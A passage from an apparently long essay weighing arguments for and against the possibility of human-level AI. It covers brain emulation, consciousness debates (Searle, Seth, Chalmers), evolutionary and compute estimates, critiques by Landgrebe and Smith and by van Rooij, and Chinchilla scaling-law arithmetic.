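where *c* is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant from quantum theory and *G* is the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, which could easily hold a brain, the number in the brackets is about 10⁶⁸. So a brain has a finite number of states, but a description that picked out one of the states this formula allows could need more than 10⁶⁸ bits. No one could store that. The formula supports the claim that perfect simulation is possible in principle and makes it obvious that any practical simulation would have to leave almost everything out.

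Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about nature, because logic alone doesn't forbid a physical process that does something no Turing machine can do. For instance, Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Deutsch points out that a physical theory might imply that some device could do this within a fixed time. Experimenters could test the theory by using an ordinary computer to run programs that the device indicated would never stop. If one stopped, that would refute the theory. If the theory passed such tests and also explained other things, physicists would have to give up the principle.

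Deutsch compares the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could contradict but which physicists would abandon if it conflicted with their best-tested theories. Quantum theory's basic postulates don't by themselves rule out processes that would violate the principle, and Deutsch writes that the question "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better.

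Michael Nielsen, in *Quantized*, is more hopeful that someone could deduce a version of the principle from the laws of physics. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would show only that the principle follows from those laws. Experiments would still have to establish whether the laws are true and complete.

The emulation argument requires a much weaker claim than Deutsch's principle. A computer would have to be able to simulate a brain, but not a black hole, and the simulation wouldn't have to be perfect.

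### Why an approximate simulation may be enough

Nielsen also proposes relaxing Deutsch's principle to allow approximations, provided they can be as close as anyone likes. This answers the simplest objection based on analog processes, which vary continuously instead of jumping between separate values. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth lists several such processes in the brain, including electromagnetic fields, the precise timing of signals, and chemicals that spread freely through tissue. He accepts that digital computers can simulate continuous processes but points out that the results generally won't be exact.

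A program may not need to copy a brain exactly, because a brain isn't exact either. Suppose that random disturbances constantly shift a neuron's voltage by about a tenth of a millivolt, and that a program records the voltage to the nearest thousandth of a millivolt. The rounding error is then at most one two-hundredth of the disturbance. Signals within the brain are also unreliable, and a spike often arrives at a connection between two neurons without releasing any chemical. Neurons die, body temperature rises and falls during the day, and coffee changes the brain's chemistry. People can still hold conversations and do their jobs through all this, which they couldn't do if intelligence depended on the twentieth decimal place of some voltage.

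An emulation could be as intelligent as the original person even if, as a critic may object, the brain is chaotic and tiny errors grow until the two do completely different things. She would also have had different thoughts if a few molecules had moved differently. Chaos would prevent an emulation from predicting what she will say next Tuesday, but the emulation argument doesn't require such predictions. Similarly, a weather model can produce a realistic year of weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year.

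But a brain that tolerates random noise might not tolerate every error. If a model left out a slow chemical signal, it would be wrong in the same direction in billions of cells, and the errors might add up instead of cancelling out. Seth also doubts that a simplified description of a brain could leave out the chemistry and still predict its behaviour. Computer engineers deliberately separate software from hardware, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing about the electrons in the chip. Nothing required evolution to separate the brain's thinking from its chemistry so cleanly, so there may be no such description.

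If Seth is right, an emulation would have to include much finer detail and would need far more computing power, but it would not be physically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the mind is physical but object to the claim that people could build such a machine, arguing that nobody can obtain the models the simulation would need.

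Some analog process in the brain might still do something that no digital approximation could capture, however fine. It would have to be a process like the one Penrose proposed, and nobody has identified one. If somebody did, AGI would require a different kind of hardware. Analog computers already exist, and some experimental devices connect living neurons to ordinary electronics.

### Would an emulation be intelligent?

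Some critics accept that a computer could reproduce the brain's behaviour but deny that it would have a mind. The best-known argument for this is Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back characters that form excellent answers. He has done everything that a computer running a program does, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

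One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He also considered a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which is what the emulation argument requires. He imagined a man running the simulation by turning valves on water pipes that stood in for the neurons, and claimed that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

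Chalmers disagrees with Searle, but he avoids having to settle the dispute in the emulation argument by stipulating that intelligence is measured by behaviour. Searle's room does give excellent answers in Chinese, and a machine that could do everything people do would be AGI even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

This stipulation partly settles the question by definition, but it also makes clear what the dispute is about. Anyone who thinks that flexible, competent behaviour requires real understanding is predicting that a machine without understanding will fail at some task. Searle's argument doesn't support that prediction, because his room passes every test by assumption.

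In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that simulating a brain would not produce consciousness unless consciousness is itself a kind of computation. He compares this to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated digestive system, which doesn't digest anything. In a LessWrong discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, one commenter replies that a simulated calculator really does add.

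Both observations are correct. Chalmers explains that some properties depend on what a thing is made of, while others depend only on how its parts affect one another. A simulation doesn't preserve the first kind, such as being wet, but it does preserve the second, which is why a simulated computer is a computer. Chalmers thinks consciousness is a property of the second kind, and Seth thinks it probably isn't.

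Most intelligent behaviour resembles calculation more than a storm, because simulating it produces the real result. A simulated chess player's move is a real move, and a simulated mathematician's proof is a real proof. Simulated digestion feeds nobody because people need actual nutrients, but they mostly need information from an accountant, which a computer can deliver on a screen. Manual work would also require a robot body.

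Seth's own view is a form of biological naturalism, which he defines as the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also makes such guesses about the inside of the body, and uses them to keep heart rate, blood oxygen and other quantities within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive are experiences of this regulation. Because the processes that keep a body alive extend down to the chemistry of each cell, he suspects a system without that chemistry would feel nothing.

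Seth admits he has no decisive argument for this and that it is a minority view. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Experts are divided on conscious machines. *AI and Consciousness* counts Seth and Searle among the prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. But it also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

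The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to the question of AGI. Seth uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is based on what a system can do, and he thinks a system could in principle be intelligent without being conscious. He allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If it were necessary, and only living things could be conscious, people could do some task that no lifeless machine could. Seth doesn't identify such a task. Until somebody does, biological naturalism is a reason to doubt that a machine could feel anything, but it isn't a reason to doubt that a machine could do a person's job.

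### Replacing neurons one at a time

A famous thought experiment combines the questions about behaviour and consciousness. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron in a woman's brain and learns how the neuron responds to every pattern of signals. Once it can reproduce those responses perfectly, it replaces the neuron, receiving the same signals from neighbouring cells and sending them the same signals in return. Other devices then replace the rest of her neurons one by one.

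If every replacement is perfect, her muscles receive the same signals as before, so she talks, works and solves problems as she always did. That would mean a machine without neurons could behave as intelligently as a person, which is the conclusion the emulation argument requires. This conclusion follows from assuming perfect replacements, whatever happens to her consciousness.

Chalmers then argues that she would remain conscious. If she didn't, her consciousness would have to vanish suddenly or fade away. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. The devices could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and then replacing one tiny part of it would have made the difference, which is hard to believe. If it faded, she would at some stage see the world in black and white, for instance, while still describing red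 sunsets and sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would stay the same throughout.

A critic can accept everything about her behaviour and still reject this last step. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Seth reports, argues that the thought experiment begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, her experience would change as the material disappeared, however strange that seems. She wouldn't have to notice, because her experience could change without her experiencing the change. She would still say she felt fine, since the devices send her mouth the same signals as the neurons did.

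Other critics deny that a device could perfectly replace a neuron, and this objection does bear on behaviour. Seth cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A silicon device has no metabolism, so Seth argues that a perfect substitute would need an artificial one. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain and passes straight through cell membranes, so a device would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes that such differences would inevitably change how the whole brain works and how the person behaves.

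The first of these examples is weaker than it looks, because a device could calculate how much waste the original neuron would have produced and fire when that neuron would have fired, without producing any waste itself. Nitric oxide is a harder problem, because the remaining biological neurons need the actual gas. But this difficulty comes from mixing devices with living cells. A computer simulation of the whole brain would only have to keep track of how much gas there would be at each place. So neuron replacement might be impossible even if whole-brain emulation were possible. In that case Chalmers would lose his best argument that an emulation would be conscious, but he would keep the argument that it would be intelligent.

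The critics are also right that a small error in one replacement can't be ignored when there are more than eighty billion neurons to replace. The brain tolerates noise, so many errors would probably do no harm, but only experiments could show which ones. The devices might also change the woman's behaviour without making her less intelligent, for example by making her more irritable or changing her taste in music. To refute the emulation argument, a critic would have to show that every possible set of replacements, and every possible simulation, would lose some ability that people have.

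### Possible, but by what method and when?

None of the objections gives a strong reason to think that human-level machine intelligence is physically impossible. The case that it is possible is strongest for artificial systems in general, because it needs little more than the premise that the brain works by physical processes. The case is somewhat weaker for digital computers, because it also requires that a computer could approximate the processes that intelligence depends on. That is probably true, but future discoveries in physics or biology could overturn it.

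The argument doesn't support the method claim. An LLM isn't an emulation of a brain, and its artificial neurons are far simpler than living ones. Someone can be certain that a faithful copy of a brain would be intelligent and still doubt that a text predictor will ever be intelligent. Chalmers mentions several routes to human-level AI besides emulation, including machine learning, artificial evolution and writing the program directly, and says his arguments don't show which will succeed first.

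The argument also does not establish when human-level AI will arrive, because brains are physical whether it is near or centuries away. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The argument should still change the mind of someone who gives near-term AGI no chance because she thinks no machine could ever think. She has to give up that reason and find another way to judge how likely people are to build such a machine.

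## Whether people could ever build such a machine

Even if a human-level machine is physically possible, building one may be too hard for people. Evolution provides some evidence about how hard it is. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything or planning ahead. Engineers can do both, so it seems they should be able to produce human-level intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air can fly.

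Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke this reasoning into steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence isn't extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it isn't extremely hard for evolution, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The claim that people could build such a machine depends on only the first three premises. The third depends on how good engineers are compared with evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this has to come from outside the argument. Engineers have built machines that fly faster and do arithmetic better than anything that evolved, but nobody has built a machine that grows from a seed and heals its own wounds.

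Engineers might need less ingenuity if they could rerun evolution inside a computer, by varying programs at random, keeping the best and repeating. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what this would cost. They put the world's insects at 10¹⁹, gave each one a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons and added a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would therefore need to perform

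$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Their full range, which allows for cruder and finer models, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. By comparison, 100,000 modern AI chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second manage 10²⁰ between them. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as its endless contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Nobody should count on this route.

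### Would people exist however unlikely they were?

The second premise is not as safe as it looks, because people would find that evolution had produced them however unlikely that was. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asked the question would live on a planet where it had evolved, because there would be nobody on the others to ask.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers haven't settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman finds herself in one of these rooms.

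Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of the group that exists. She gives heads and tails equal odds at first. If she then learns that her room is one of the first ten, she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she also counts her existence as evidence for whichever outcome creates more people, so she starts by thinking tails 100 times as likely. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms then makes the odds even.

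On the first assumption, human existence is equally likely whether or not intelligence evolves easily, so it is no evidence that it does. On the second, it is overwhelming evidence, because there would be vastly more people if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation. The objection seems right, because under the second assumption, anyone who thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like her must become certain that it does.

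Intelligence that evolved outside the human line is more useful evidence, because we could have existed without it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools separately from the human line. Crows did too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The path from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore can't have required extraordinary luck at every stage. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so evolution may have needed that luck earlier. It may also have needed it later, since only one line reached human-level intelligence.

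The timing of human evolution also suggests that it required only a few very improbable steps. The Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years before the sun makes it too hot, and people appeared after roughly 80% of that time. If evolution had to pass *n* steps in order, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the whole period, then about 0.8ⁿ of the planets that pass them all in time would do so within the first 80%. That fraction is 21% for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. With only a few such steps, it is unlikely that more than one fell in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

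This evidence moderately supports the second premise, mostly for the period after nervous systems appeared. Engineers could succeed even if the premise is false, because they have billions of working brains to study.

### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causal processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which matches only its outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would contain the memory or report that it was missing. To make an emulation, researchers have to record neurons' activity in a living animal, map their connections after it dies, and fit a working model to both.

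*C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with about 300 neurons, is the obvious place to start. Biologists published a map of the connections between its neurons, called a connectome, in 1986, after 15 years of work, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet follow a scent or learn. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduced the worm's zigzag movement and some simple responses to its surroundings.

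Forty years haven't been enough to emulate the worm's 300 neurons, so a sceptic can fairly doubt that anyone will emulate the human brain's 86 billion. One reason for the slow progress is that the map of the worm's connections leaves out things that matter. When researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't follow the mapped connections, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Recordings meant to capture the whole nervous system still cover only about half the neurons. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

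Brain mapping has improved much faster than brain modelling. The cost of mapping each neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Researchers have mapped the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and more recently a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

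In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a fly's connectome, or neural wiring map, into a working model. Each artificial neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model was not trained on examples of fly behaviour, but stimulating its taste neurons activated the neurons that control feeding. This is evidence that a wiring map captures much of what a brain does.

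A startup called Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Its engineers' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. But the brain model controls the body through only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. The engineers chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The fly's vision barely affects what it does, and it has no hunger, hormones or ability to learn.

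Two weeks later, another team showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. If a network based on a worm's connectome can make a virtual fly walk, the walking is very weak evidence that anyone has modelled a fly's brain correctly. The same caution applies to the videos that followed the release of the male fly's connectome. Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. He explains that the "fly" playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

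Mammal brains are much harder to map. Researchers have densely reconstructed at most a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 120,000 of the whole brain's roughly 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the results by hand would add $7–21 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Better AI tools have since sharply cut the cost of checking. For a human brain, the images alone would take up more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

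More money may not solve the problem of recording neural activity. Microscopes can scan a dead brain over several years, but activity has to be recorded in a living one, and physical limits may prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a large brain at once. If so, researchers would have to work out what each neuron does from its structure, which they can't yet do reliably. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. That is a reasonable guess, though several goals of Europe's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a budget of about €1 billion, proved harder than expected. The possibility of emulation makes it more likely that people will eventually build AGI, because they wouldn't have to understand intelligence first, but it offers almost no support for AGI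 within ten years.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Other designs might need far less biological detail, but they would still need enough computing power. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. One of his estimates starts from the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second that the brain's connections carry in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to process each spike, it would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

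Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at Carlsmith's rate from birth to the age of thirty would perform

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly twenty times as much. If Carlsmith's figure is about right, a sceptic can't argue that computers are too weak. But GPT-4 was not AGI, so this much computing isn't enough by itself.

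The figure is also very uncertain. Based on the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom quote, simulating 10¹¹ very simple neurons would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, while a model that tracks the electrical currents in each neuron would take about 10¹⁷. More detailed models would take 10²⁰ or more. If intelligence required 10²¹ FLOP per second, simulating thirty years would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and the 100,000 chips mentioned earlier would need about three centuries to perform them.

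The comparison with a thirty-year-old also leaves out evolution. A baby's brain starts with a structure and ways of learning that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas GPT-4 started with random parameters. Carlsmith estimated only the computing power needed to run a program as capable as the brain, not the computation needed to find one. Someone who multiplies his figure by thirty years to estimate the computation needed for training assumes that engineers already have a learning method as good as a child's. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level machines by around 2010. Computers that fast existed by then, but nobody knew how to program them to match human abilities.

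### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever find the right program. Their case has roughly four premises:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and such systems are non-ergodic.
2. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
3. People can't write down an adequate model of a complex system.
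4. A machine can't learn one from data either, because learning works only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and in non-ergodic systems they don't.

They conclude that AGI is impossible, whatever the hardware.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at very many cases at once. Dice are a simple example, since a thousand rolls of one die average about the same as one roll of a thousand dice. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across many players is

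$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05,$$

so their average wealth grows by 5% per round. But a single player who wins half the time grows by a typical factor of

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949,$$

which is a loss of about 5% per round. After a hundred rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average.

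The example shows why an average over many people can mislead one person, but not that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. Those two factors and their probabilities model this one completely, and a program could learn them from a few hundred rounds. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack such recurrent patterns. But their argument then depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and the human world is full of patterns. Customers complain about similar things every year, and a doctor's new patient usually has a known disease.

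The fourth premise also wrongly assumes that without a guarantee of success, failure is certain. Landgrebe and Smith are right that when the distribution shifts, good results in training don't guarantee good results afterwards. But a learner may still do well if the new situations share enough with the old ones. Most people who learned to drive in Paris can drive safely in Madrid, though they have no mathematical guarantee of it.

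People are the hardest case for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Yet a brain has only what evolution and its own experience have given it, and both came from the past. If no system shaped by past data could cope with a changing world, people couldn't either. People do cope, so either something learned from the past still applies when the world changes, or the brain has some other way of coping. Landgrebe and Smith would say it has another way, because they don't think the brain works by running a mathematical model. But they count a trained neural network as an implicit model, and a brain whose connections change with experience looks like one in much the same way. They would have to identify what the brain does differently and explain why no machine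 could do it.

The second premise is stricter than AGI requires. A machine can match an accountant's work without reproducing the accountant's brain, just as a calculator adds correctly without modeling one. Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path through a non-ergodic world and couldn't forecast that world, but every person has the same limitation.

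They have better grounds for doubting that anyone could measure a brain in full, and the worm shows how much the available data leave out. They also predict that if evaluators keep writing new tests and hide them from developers, machines will fail on sequences of tokens that were absent from the training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. If they mean problems with an unfamiliar structure, the prediction is worth taking seriously, and it doesn't depend on their proof.

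### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody could make a machine human-like by training it on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, with error-free examples of how people act in various situations. She must find a program, within a fixed length limit, that responds in human-like ways noticeably more often than random guessing would.

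Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the engineer's problem is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows explosively as the situations become more complicated. Similarly, each extra dial on a combination lock multiplies the number of combinations by ten. The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for the engineer's problem would also provide one for another problem that most mathematicians believe has no fast solution. They conclude that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys" that only look human-like.

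In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied that van Rooij and colleagues' proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. Proving that a problem is intractable in general only requires finding some extremely hard cases, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour, a particular kind of data, is one of them. Finding the shortest route through a large number of towns is also intractable in general, but delivery companies still find very good routes.

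Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove something about human behaviour in particular. They would also have to consider the inductive biases of real learning systems, their built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. A method that fails on arbitrary data may still do well on data that suit its biases.

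His reply seems to refute the claimed proof that AGI is out of reach. Children learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, so learning from this kind of data can't be intractable for every learner. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children start with biases that evolution took a very long time to find, and that engineers would have to find them too. That may be difficult, but the theorem doesn't establish how difficult, so the question is again how lucky evolution was.

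### Knowledge that nobody can write down

An older objection is that human skill depends on knowledge people can't put into words. A cyclist can't state the rules she uses to stay upright, and most people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that most expertise is tacit. He thought experts size up a situation and respond by relying on a background sense of what matters, which comes from their bodies, goals and culture. He concluded that programmers could never capture this sense in formal rules.

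Dreyfus was mostly right to criticise the field's early optimism and the AI of his time, which consisted largely of rules that programmers wrote by hand. But his argument depends on the premise that a computer can know only what somebody has put into rules, and that isn't true of neural networks. Developers can train a network to recognise faces by showing it examples, and they can't explain how it recognises them any better than people can explain how they do it themselves. The computer still follows exact rules of arithmetic, but those rules don't describe faces, much as the laws of chemistry that govern neurons don't describe them.

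Ragnar Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, tries to defend the argument against this reply. He accepts that machine learning has produced impressive systems for particular purposes, but argues that computers still aren't in the world. They don't grow up, belong to a culture or act among other people, and he thinks human-like intelligence requires all of this.

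People have long disagreed about how much of a body intelligence needs. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and had never used her hands but had learned a great deal from books others read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body that moved through the world, and feelings like other people's. Her case shows that someone can learn much of what people know through language, but it can't show what a learner with no body would miss.

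Landgrebe and Smith add that nobody could ever collect suitable training data for practical intelligence, because it works unconsciously. But the data don't have to describe the skill. A robot that tries to pick up a cup and drops it gets useful information from its cameras and motors, even if nobody can explain what a good grip involves. Such learning may be slow and expensive, and robots may be much harder to train than chatbots.

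Fjelland's conditions also allow for human-level AI, because engineers could build a machine with a body and let it spend years among people. If he is right about what intelligence requires, they would have to build that kind of machine, and a system that learns mainly from text would fall short, however large.

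## Whether more computing power and data lead to general intelligence

Many people at AI companies disagree with Fjelland. They expect systems that learn mainly from text to reach human-level intelligence, because enlarging such systems has already made them far more capable. *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025), by Benjamin Todd of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives one of the fullest versions of this argument. His October 2026 update, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, uses "AGI" to mean a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, which is a higher standard than matching them.

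In its purest form, the argument from scaling has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers increase its size, data and compute.
2. Models with lower error can do more kinds of task.
3. Developers can keep increasing these inputs until the models reach human level.
4. They won't need any further kind of discovery on the way.

If all four are true, the method claim follows, and the speed at which the inputs grow gives a date.

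Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay reviewing seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people knew about the task. This helped for a while, but simpler methods that could use more computing power, by searching through more possibilities or learning from more examples, eventually did much better. This history is a good reason not to rely on hand-written rules. Still, as the failure of Moravec's forecast showed, computing power doesn't help much until someone finds a method that can use it.

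### How prediction error falls as models grow

To score an LLM, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, change the sign, and average the results over a large body of text. This average is the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

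Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how loss depends on scale. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. The results fitted a simple formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always guess how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

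Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model's size has to halve its data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model four times larger. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests and beat it by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

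For two years, companies had been building models that were much too large for their data, partly because of a scaling law. The law fit the experiments behind it well, but Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of its error to those experiments using the same training schedule for every model, whatever the amount of data. A scaling law describes the results of a particular way of training, and it may fail when developers train differently.

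The newer formula needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants didn't fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original team confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The published uncertainty was also far too small. It would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

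The correction strengthened the practical advice. The faulty constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which matches the team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice robust.

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss should be

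$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.$$

Now suppose that a developer has ten times the compute and makes both the model and its data √10, or about 3.2, times larger. The last two terms fall to about 0.055 and 0.049, so the loss falls to 1.921. That is less than 3% lower. But no developer can remove the 1.817 that belongs to the text itself, and the part above it has fallen by 34%. (With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, before rounding, the cut would be about 30%.)

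| Compute | Loss | Loss above the floor of 1.817 | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.974 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 0.104 | 14.6% |
| 100 times as much | 1.886 | 0.069 | 15.2% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.863 | 0.046 | 15.5% |

The last column shows the loss converted back into a probability, which could not exceed 16.2%. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and removes about a third of the remaining loss, so halving the remaining loss takes about fifty times the compute.

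The table becomes less reliable towards the bottom. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than half the improvement from the first tenfold increase and about two thirds of the improvement still possible after a thousandfold one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The first premise is well supported for moderate increases, but nobody can use this formula to calculate exactly how much better a model with a thousand times the compute would predict text.

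### Why lower error does not reveal which abilities will appear

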